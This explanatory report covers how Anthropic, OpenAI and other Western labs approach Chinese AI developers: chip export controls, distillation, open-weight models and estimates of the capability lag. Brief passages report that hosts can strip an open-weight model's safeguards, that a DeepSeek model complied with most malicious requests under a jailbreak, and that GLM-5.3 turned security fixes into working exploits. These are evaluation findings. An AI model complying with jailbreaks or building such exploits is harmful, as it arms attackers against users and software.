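# How Western frontier AI companies differ on engaging Chinese AI developers

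## What do Western AI companies disagree about when they talk about China?

Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the state of the art, disagree about how to deal with China. In June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference in Beijing that China should help shape the rules for AI safety. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that democracies must lead in AI. The other Western labs with a stake in the argument are Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, ByteDance and Zhipu (now called Z.ai).

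It is tempting to sort the labs into hawks and doves. The trouble is that those labels roll five separate questions into one:

1. Should a lab talk to Chinese experts about safety?
2. Should American firms sell China the chips that AI runs on?
3. Should Chinese firms have the use of American models, whether as customers or as a source of training data?
4. How should companies and governments treat the Chinese models that anyone can download?
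5. Should the United States and China slow AI down together?

A lab can be open on one of these and closed on another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was both in a September 2026 essay. He called for slower AI development, but according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, he also asked policymakers to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on chip smuggling and stop Chinese firms from copying American models without permission. He also urged democracies to hold a lead "as large as possible". President Trump took nearly the opposite position. He attacked the call to slow down but has been willing to sell China some of the chips that Amodei wants to withhold.

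### Why chips matter

Compute is the computing power, supplied by advanced chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers using a huge body of data, and every answer the finished model gives takes more computation. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure it marks as speculative. It estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released about half a year later, or roughly an eleventh as many. The newsletter ChinaTalk cites a comparison by the think tank IFP showing that the top American labs have about 16 times the compute of the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad.

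China makes its own AI chips, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes two obstacles to using them for frontier training. American limits on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to produce enough chips, and the chips' software is buggy and poorly documented compared with Nvidia's. The researchers expect Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and to accept higher costs on domestic chips when they have to use them.

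### What the United States blocks and allows

Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. The US introduced controls on AI chip sales to China in 2022 and has tightened them since. Nvidia's newer chips remain off limits; the company once lobbied to sell its Blackwell generation to China, but the Trump administration never agreed, according to *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

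The exception is the H200, a chip two generations behind Nvidia's current best. Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Sales must not reduce supply for American customers, and shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use. Buyers must follow compliance and screening procedures. An independent party must test the chips in the United States, which charges a 25% tariff on them as they pass through.

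By 11 May 2026 the department had approved 879,868 of the 3.44 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*, a reposted German news item whose figures need some caution. Approval did not guarantee delivery, and much of the resistance came from Beijing, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the Chinese government had begun to let some chips in, but that most of each company's allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 units, had to stay outside the mainland. Financial Express reported that by November around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family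 to China in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November its interim chief executive told analysts that the shipments had stopped, without explaining why.

Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting time on restricted chips in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia. The administration moved against this on 16 November 2026, but accounts differ on how strictly. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) describes a bar on advanced American chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. HeadTopics instead describes a rule that, from 19 November, data centres need a licence to rent larger amounts of capacity to firms based in China. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures.

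At the end of 2026, Washington permits some sales of an older chip, the H200, but Nvidia is selling none. When the labs argue for or against these sales, they are debating a trade that Beijing has also restricted, and the dispute over renting chips abroad may now matter more.

### Copying a model, and downloading one

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. Labs do this legitimately with their own models to get a cheaper version of their best product. The dispute is over doing it to somebody else's model at scale without permission. American officials and labs accuse Chinese firms of this, and Beijing calls the latest claims groundless. The figures on its scale come from the accusers. According to ChinaTalk's summary, Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure covered about 16 million exchanges with Claude by Chinese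 developers, roughly 13 million of them by MiniMax.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full step-by-step reasoning, the part most useful to someone copying the model. ChinaTalk points out that this protection is incomplete, because when a model writes software on a customer's machine, the customer sees every action it takes. A rival can run the code, keep what works and train on that. Closing accounts doesn't fully block access either. Merchants on Chinese shopping sites sell access to Claude through overseas relay servers, according to NDTV.

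Distillation is only one way to benefit from a competitor's lead. ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind someone else. A developer some months behind can adopt proven efficiency techniques, buy older training data at a fraction of the original price, and pick up ideas from blog posts and gossip. The newsletter estimates that without any of this, Chinese models would trail by 13 to 14 months. A lab that tries to keep its models out of Chinese hands is therefore addressing only some of these advantages.

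Open-weight models raise a different problem. Their weights, the numbers that training produces, are public, so anyone can download, run and modify them. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers send it requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives a fair account of both sides. Users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it, and rely on a version that no supplier can alter or withdraw, and some safety research is impossible without access to weights. But the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban abusers or recall the model.

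Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its built-in safeguards, as the American government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI also found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits. Z.ai evidently sees the danger, since in August it held back the weights of the successor, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of safety work because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI later used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, according to its *Open-weight models*.

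The questions of open weights and China overlap heavily because, as Epoch AI observes, nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. The overlap is incomplete, since OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba offers its Qwen3-Max only through its own service.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Much of the argument depends on the lead, meaning how many months the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Evaluators can't measure the lead directly, but they can estimate it by finding an older American model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one and counting the months between the two release dates.

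In May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models overall, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch recomputed them many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the reruns. The lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model to have a higher central score.

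Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, has a central score of 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Because the error ranges of K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap, the lenient rule can treat them as level, which shortens K2.6's measured lag by three months.

The UK AI Security Institute looked only at hacking. For its July 2026 estimate, it gave models 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks to break into step by step. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute therefore put the gap at four to seven months,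 down from six to ten in its tests of models from the first nine months of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

Other estimates, both older and newer, are roughly similar. GLM-5.2's lag in months in CAISI's July report is based on the release dates of the American models that GLM-5.2 matched.

| Estimate | What it compares | Tested on | Lag |
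|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models | Combined benchmarks | 7 months on average since 2023 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Five fields, some tests non-public | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models | Combined benchmarks | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
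| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | Overall; hacking | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed models | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Epoch AI's seven-month average goes back to 2023 and includes the long wait until May 2024 for a Chinese model to pass GPT-4. Epoch AI also uses a different matching rule, which counts two models as equal if they score within one point of each other.

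The choice of tests probably matters more. V4 Pro appeared about two months behind American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's own set. It scored 90% on a public science exam, close to the 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44% against 78% on a programming test that CAISI keeps private. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public results generally understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. A plausible reason is that their developers tune harder for the well-known tests.

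Private tests also have critics. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, objects that a couple of unusual benchmarks can swing CAISI's overall score, and that both CAISI and Epoch AI run models in a bare-bones setup instead of with the coding tools they were trained to use. This could make the measured gap too large or too small. Comparing release dates, however, understates the American lead, because American labs often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk would add about two months to correct for this. For general ability, a lead of six to eight months therefore looks better supported than one of four, though the exact number is uncertain.

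In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences between answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the American lead may have collapsed. A week later, the British and American institutes published a joint test of K3's hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 achieved the most serious kind of exploit on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models averaged 20. It did complete a simulated corporate attack in one of ten attempts, so a model that trails the strongest ones is not necessarily harmless.

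The trend is also hardest to judge in hacking. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps the British institute had recorded. In July the institute estimated that GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps. Epoch AI's October figure would place GLM-5.3, released in August, level with models from January or February, also before the jumps. The lag may have begun to grow, but the two organisations use different tasks, and a few months' difference between their figures is weak evidence of a trend.

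## What has Anthropic argued about China since 2024?

Anthropic's position on China is based on an argument that Dario Amodei began making in 2024. He expects AI to become the main source of military power, and he fears that it will let an authoritarian government repress its people without needing many humans to carry out its orders. He therefore argues that democracies should build the most powerful systems first, and that the surest way to do this is to keep advanced chips out of China. Anthropic has continued to make the case for restricting chips in essays, Senate testimony and policy papers, but its view of how much democracies and China might cooperate has changed.

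### From a coalition to a chip embargo

In October 2024, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which was mostly about what AI could do for health and poverty. He was less hopeful about peace. He saw no strong reason to think AI would inherently favour democracy, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance, so he proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The resulting advantage, even if temporary, would give the coalition military superiority to use as leverage, while it offered a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become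 isolated and would do better to stop competing and accept the same deal.

Chips were one item in that plan, but they became its centre in January 2025. DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model that performed similarly to OpenAI's o1 and appeared to have cost very little, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that export controls now mattered more, even though a Chinese company's success despite them had made them look pointless.

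Amodei began with scaling, the pattern that models get steadily better with more training computation. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods also cut the cost of reaching any given level of performance, by his guess about fourfold a year, but companies spend the savings on stronger models instead of buying fewer chips. V3, the base model for R1, cost about what that trend would predict, and he judged it close to American models seven to ten months older. DeepSeek also had plenty of chips, reportedly about 50,000 from Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth around $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the big American labs had.

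Amodei thought AI that outdoes almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers can hide a billion dollars of trade but would struggle to hide ten billion, let alone a hundred. If the controls held, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. He called this a unipolar world, and because AI can help to build better AI, the temporary lead might become a lasting one. If the controls failed, the world would be bipolar. Both sides would have such systems, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent, money and industry into military uses. Amodei wanted the unipolar world, but said the aim was to prevent Chinese military dominance and that everyone should share in AI's medical and economic benefits.

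A few weeks earlier, he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, had argued for tighter controls in the Wall Street Journal. They wrote that Huawei's Ascend chips were far less capable than Nvidia's and that China might not even be able to make enough of them.

Anthropic also made this argument to governments. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it named three priorities for the next summit. The first was the need for democracies to lead in AI, and the others were AI's security risks and its effect on jobs. In April it commented on the diffusion rule, an American regulation published that January that sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) backed the rule but asked for changes. The rule let buyers in the middle tier get the equivalent of 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40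 million, without a licence. Anthropic wanted a lower limit, because smugglers could make repeated purchases just below the existing one. It also wanted more money for enforcement, and noted that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. It proposed letting middle-tier countries with secure data centres buy more chips under agreements between governments.

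In the same text, under the heading "DeepSeek Shows Controls Work", Anthropic reported that Chinese companies call chip restrictions their main constraint and need two to four times as much power to match American results. This seems to conflict with what Amodei wrote in January, that DeepSeek had not been substantially more resource-constrained than American companies. Both can be true if the controls had barely begun to take effect. That was roughly Amodei's view, since he expected the gap in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres. But in that case, DeepSeek's early models are poor evidence that the controls either work or have failed.

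In December 2025, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra (2025), told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that chips deserve so much attention because China meaningfully lags only in compute, which governments can restrict. He said China is ahead or strong in most of the other things AI needs. In his account, it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, trains far more scientists and engineers, and has a manufacturing and defence base more than twice as large.

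Chhabra asked Congress and the administration to keep chips like the H200 off the market in China and to extend the equipment controls to parts and servicing. He also wanted them to stop companies headquartered in China from renting restricted chips or using frontier American models. Anthropic had already cut off its own Chinese-owned customers. He proposed that the United States draw up voluntary standards for trusted AI with its allies.

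The administration allowed H200 sales to China anyway. In a January 2026 interview at Davos, Amodei said that the sales were "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). The comparison depends on his forecast that AI will be decisive. If AI instead turns out to be a very useful commercial technology, the chips are more like machine tools than the scarce ingredient of a weapon.

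Amodei repeated the comparison the same month in *The Adolescence of Technology* and explained the reasoning behind it. He wrote that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years. On that reasoning, controls need to hold China back only until the critical period ends. He also argued that controls would serve safety, because delaying China would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully.

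### Two versions of 2028

In May 2026, Anthropic gathered these arguments into one policy paper, *2028*. The paper describes two ways the world could look in 2028, by which time the company expects transformative AI to have arrived.

In the scenario Anthropic wants, Washington has tightened the controls, disrupted distillation and sped up the use of AI at home. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American lab makes a leap comparable to April 2026's Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. Democracies write the rules for the technology, and the United States has more leverage over Beijing on trade, security and AI governance.

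In the other scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing has pushed its companies and security services to adopt AI faster, so China's economy and armed forces benefit more from its slightly weaker models than America's do from better ones. Chinese hackers have got deeper into critical infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across poorer countries on older Chinese chips. China can spare these chips because its home market is served by American ones, whether licensed, smuggled or rented abroad.

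The second scenario's gap of a few months is about what evaluators measured in 2026, so that scenario is close to the present situation continuing for two more years. The first would require the lead to double or triple. Anthropic presents its task mainly as keeping an existing advantage, but it is asking for a lead in models that the United States does not yet have.

Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts:

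1. Intelligence: which countries develop the most capable models.
2. Domestic adoption: which countries put AI to best use in business and government.
3. Global distribution: whose chips and models the world economy runs on.
4. Resilience: which countries stay politically stable through the economic upheaval.

Anthropic considers model intelligence the most important part of the AI competition with China, but it accepts that China could lose on intelligence and still come out ahead by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply. It also mentions resilience but does not discuss it further. It dislikes the word "race" because it expects the competition to continue without a definite end.

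Anthropic's three policy requests follow from its account of how Chinese labs keep up. First, it wants the government to close the loopholes in the chip controls: smuggling, foreign data centres and gaps in the rules on chipmaking equipment. American law restricts the sale of chips but did not then cover remote use, and Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in South-East Asia on chips they could not legally import. Second, it wants Congress to make clear that large-scale unauthorised distillation is illegal, and to make it easier for American labs to share information about it with each other and with the government. Third, it wants the administration to keep promoting American chips and models abroad, so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese ones.

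The paper's requests do not mention the H200. Amodei had called licensed H200 sales crazy four months earlier, but the paper addresses them only indirectly, as part of the loosening of export controls that leads to the second scenario.

Some of the paper's supporting details were soon out of date. Anthropic wrote that Chinese labs seemed to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models private, but two months later Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights. Anthropic also pointed out that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. It cited a CAISI test in which a 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The general criticism may still hold, but the refusals of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and the delayed release of its successor's weights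 suggest that at least one Chinese lab had become more careful.

### A coalition that might admit others

In June 2026, Amodei proposed the entente again in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with more detail but without the word "entente". He compared a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He proposed a global coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also align their safety rules, spread AI's economic benefits among themselves, and defend each other with AI and against it. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home.

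The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards. Ideally the whole world would join. Amodei wants the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion to grow over time. He does not discuss China as a possible member, but the condition on repression would require its government to give up the AI surveillance and censorship he says it practices. The offer is open to China in principle, but Beijing would probably see it as a demand to change its political system.

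The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the original strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests, regardless of one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. The left-wing American magazine Current Affairs objected that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm an aggressive American government.

The second charge is only partly fair. In his January essay, Amodei ranked the Chinese Communist Party first on his list of threats, democracies that are competitive in AI second, and AI companies fourth. He wanted clear prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and domestic propaganda, and suggested treating some offensive uses of autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity. But most of his safeguards protect a democracy's own citizens. He said much less about what would restrain a coalition with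 overwhelming military superiority in its dealings with countries outside it.

### The July statement on open-weight models

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 led to reports that American officials were considering banning Chinese open-weight models. Other labs signed an open letter defending such models, but Anthropic did not, which added to suspicion that it wanted a ban to protect its own closed models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei responded on 27 July that he had "never advocated" a ban.

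In the statement, published by Anthropic, he wrote that his main fear is an authoritarian government having better AI than the United States, whether or not the model's weights are public. In his view, the most dangerous model might be one that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry. His second fear is that someone will use a powerful model for a cyber or biological attack, or that the model itself will behave dangerously. He thinks open weights increase this second risk, but that forbidding American businesses to use open-weight models would not stop an attacker, who is unlikely to be a legitimate American business.

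He asked for three other things. Two were familiar requests, to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, including by stopping smuggling, and to crack down on industrial-scale distillation. The third was mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic also stated its premise about chips most strongly here. It said that because of scaling laws and China's limited domestic production, China "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips". It argued that distillation can bring China within a few months of the frontier, but no closer.

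### How much cooperation?

Anthropic's argument about chips barely changed between 2024 and July 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found Amodei's January 2026 essay entirely consistent with his earlier statements, and on chips that is clearly right. Anthropic's position on cooperation with China changed more.

In the 2024 essay, a determined adversary's only role was to eventually give up and accept the coalition's terms. The 2025 texts added little to this. In Paris, Anthropic called for more international discussion of AI's security risks but did not mention China. Chhabra told the senators that the Chinese Communist Party does not seek coexistence with the United States, and the standards he proposed were for allies.

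Anthropic first showed limited openness to cooperation in January 2026. Amodei described himself as generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI. He argued that if the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement on them. He made an exception for biological weapons, because treaties already prohibit their development and even dictatorships do not want bioterrorists to cause mass casualties.

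Anthropic's May paper includes a passage supporting safety dialogue with AI experts in China "when possible". Anthropic says there that some risks from frontier AI require engagement between the two countries, and that such talks go best when the United States has a large lead. However, none of the paper's three policy requests concerns dialogue. Together, they would tighten controls on China in several ways.

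In its July statement, Anthropic went further, saying that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would need to take part. Amodei thought that this "may actually be possible", and pointed back to his remark about biological weapons as support. But he wants tests for biological, cyber and alignment risks, and a shared interest in stopping bioterrorism covers only the first. Cyber is the hardest case, because both governments hack other states and may not want to reveal what their models can do.

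Still, in six months Amodei had gone from accepting one narrow exception to supporting a safety regime that cannot work without Beijing's participation. He continued to support all the restrictions, and two months later he was also calling for slower development.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Anthropic calls the export controls "incredibly successful". What evidence there is supports a more modest claim.

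The controls do seem to have widened the gap in chips, as Amodei predicted. In January 2025 he thought DeepSeek's stock of chips was within a factor of two or three of that of the major American labs. A later comparison by the think tank IFP gives the top American labs about 16 times the compute of the top Chinese ones. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers one company's reported stock of chips and the second covers the computing power of several labs. American labs have also spent far more, so the controls may not explain the whole gap.

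The gap between the models has not widened along with the gap in compute. Amodei estimated that DeepSeek V3 was seven to ten months behind, which is hard to distinguish from the six to eight months that looks best supported for 2026. If compute drives capability as strongly as Anthropic says, the Chinese models should have fallen further behind.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5. K2.5's successor, K2.6, came out eight months after GPT-5 and scored slightly higher on Epoch's index. If better methods cut the computation needed fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, eight months of progress accounts for a factor of about 2.5. Assuming K2.6 took about as much computation as K2.5, this rough calculation leaves a factor of about four that something else must explain.

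Anthropic's answer would be distillation, which Amodei describes as much more compute-efficient than training from scratch. That could be right, and Anthropic has recorded millions of suspicious exchanges with Claude, which shows that distillation is happening on a large scale. But Moonshot's engineers may also be unusually good, or Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, may be off. Following is also easier in ways that no law can prevent. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind without any of the advantages of following, which is still near the bottom of Anthropic's 12 to 24 month range. Washington can only hope to remove some of those advantages. A 24-month gap would require a much worse chip shortage than Chinese labs have faced so far.

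There is better evidence that the chip shortage hurts Chinese labs. Anthropic cites executives at leading Chinese labs who name chips as a chief constraint and worry about falling further behind. It dismisses Chinese officials and state media who call the export controls futile, because they are probably trying to influence American policy. That suspicion is reasonable, but it applies to the executives too, since they want more chips and blaming Washington gives their labs an excuse for missed targets. Buyers' behavior is more convincing than either group's statements. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Customers wouldn't take part in a scheme that large if they could do without the chips. The case is also evidence that some chips get past the controls.

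In January 2025 Amodei asked whether China could get millions of chips, and he doubted that smugglers could supply them. Judging by the known cases, he seems to have been right. Licensing was a larger threat to his plan, but Beijing, more than American controls, kept the approved H200s off the mainland.

Chhabra asked the Senate where the United States would be without the controls. The steady Chinese lag doesn't settle the question, because it could mean that the controls do little or that they hold back Chinese labs that would otherwise have caught up. The evidence on chips makes the second explanation more likely, since a developer with several times as much compute would be expected to train better models. But the claim that tighter controls would extend the lead to a year or two is a forecast. The administration's move in November 2026 against renting restricted chips abroad will be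 its first real test, and the effects will take months to appear in new models.

### Will Chinese chipmaking stay far behind?

The other premise is better supported, at least for a few years. According to an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, which are made only by the Dutch company ASML. It also cannot mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

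The Huawei figures are projections, and they describe a share, which can fall even while output rises. If Huawei doubled its production and Nvidia quadrupled its own, Huawei's share would still drop from 4% to 2%. The figures also compare only Huawei and Nvidia. Counting Nvidia's American rivals, including Google and Amazon with their in-house chips, would widen the gap, and counting other Chinese chipmakers would narrow it.

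They are also hard to reconcile with what Chhabra had told the Senate five months earlier. Chhabra said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American designers likely produced a hundred times as many. Those figures imply a gap of around 400 to one in total computing power, whereas 4% implies 25 to one. The estimates may differ partly because they count different things, but a sixteenfold discrepancy suggests that the exact numbers are unreliable.

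The competition between labs should be measured by available compute rather than chip production, because Chinese developers also use chips that they stockpiled, smuggled, bought under licence or rented abroad. Anthropic cites a study in which the American advantage in available compute would be roughly 11 to one, but only if Washington tightens its restrictions. That advantage is large but far smaller than the one in chipmaking.

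Epoch AI, which does not sell chips, broadly agrees with Anthropic about the next few years. It expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training during that time, but does not predict that the gap will last beyond it. Anthropic's argument requires the premise to hold only until about 2028, so Epoch's forecast provides most of the support it needs.

How long it lasts depends partly on other countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby describes AI competition as a matter of choke points, places in a supply chain where one side holds a strong position. He points out that the United States is not self-sufficient either, since it relies on Dutch lithography machines and on chip factories in Taiwan and elsewhere in East Asia. American controls on equipment therefore work only as far as allies cooperate. Chhabra conceded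 that the controls were "working but not well enough", because the allied rules came too late to prevent stockpiling and still allowed Chinese factories to get parts and servicing.

Critics have long objected that export controls defeat themselves by driving China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls began and has little to show for the money. The point about timing is strong, and Beijing's treatment of the H200 reinforces it, since the Chinese government evidently wants to replace American chips whether or not Washington will sell them. But this also weakens Anthropic's warning about legal sales. If Beijing turns chips away, licensing them helps Chinese labs less than Amodei's comparison with North Korea suggests, at least until Beijing decides it needs the computing power more than it needs to protect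 Huawei.

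## How has OpenAI's position on China changed since 2023?

OpenAI's public statements about China have varied much more than Anthropic's. Since 2023, its leaders have invited Chinese scientists to help make AI safe, called for a coalition to keep authoritarian governments behind in AI, doubted that chip controls work, and proposed international bodies that may or may not include China. Some of these statements came weeks apart, so either OpenAI kept changing its mind or it says different things to different audiences.

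### From Beijing to "democratic AI"

In May 2023, Altman told Congress that the United States should create an agency to license powerful models. A week later, according to Quartz, he and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority for AI more intelligent than people. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

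On 10 June Altman told the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, by video that China should play a key role in shaping safety rules. He said the stakes for global cooperation had "never been higher" (The Japan Times, 2023). MLex's *OpenAI CEO calls for China contribution in global cooperation on AI regulation* reported that he also hoped Chinese researchers would contribute to the work. He added that OpenAI planned to open-source more of its models to help with safety, though The Star's *OpenAI’s CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* noted that he gave no date and named no model.

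Thirteen months later he wrote in a very different tone for the Washington Post. The article appeared in July 2024, the same month that OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its models. The world had to choose, he argued, between a future in which the United States and its allies spread AI and its benefits, and one in which authoritarian governments use it to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He pointed out that China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*, listed the four steps that Altman wanted an American-led coalition to take:

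1. Improve security, so that the coalition keeps its lead.
2. Build far more data centres and power plants.
3. Adopt a "commercial diplomacy policy" that sets out export controls and rules on foreign investment.
4. Find new ways for the world to agree on norms for AI. One example was ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names.

In the third step, Altman asked Washington to clarify how it would apply export controls, including which chips, training data and code could be kept in data centres abroad, but he did not ask for tighter controls. Under the fourth step, he wrote that agreeing on norms would require the United States to keep talking to China, so he left Beijing a role in setting the rules even in his most combative article.

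Altman published this about three months before Amodei proposed his entente. Both men wanted democracies to band together, protect their lead and use the technology to attract other countries. Altman thought open-source models would help bind those countries to the coalition. He wrote that exporting AI also means "exporting the values that the technology upholds", as quoted by the technology news site The Decoder. They differed mainly over chips. Amodei wanted to block or delay adversaries' access to them, while Altman put more weight on building American capacity.

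### DeepSeek and the Senate

OpenAI's language about China was harshest in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1. In a submission for the White House's AI action plan, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled and compared it to Huawei, arguing that Beijing could compel the company to alter its models to cause harm. OpenAI suggested that the countries with the freest access to American AI should ban Chinese chips and models that create security risks. It also asked for relief from US state AI laws and the freedom to train on copyrighted material, saying both were necessary to stay ahead of China.

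Calling DeepSeek "state-controlled" overstated the case, since the company grew out of a privately owned hedge fund. Chinese law gives the authorities wide powers to demand a company's cooperation, which is a good reason to keep DeepSeek's models out of sensitive systems. But having those powers is different from running the company.

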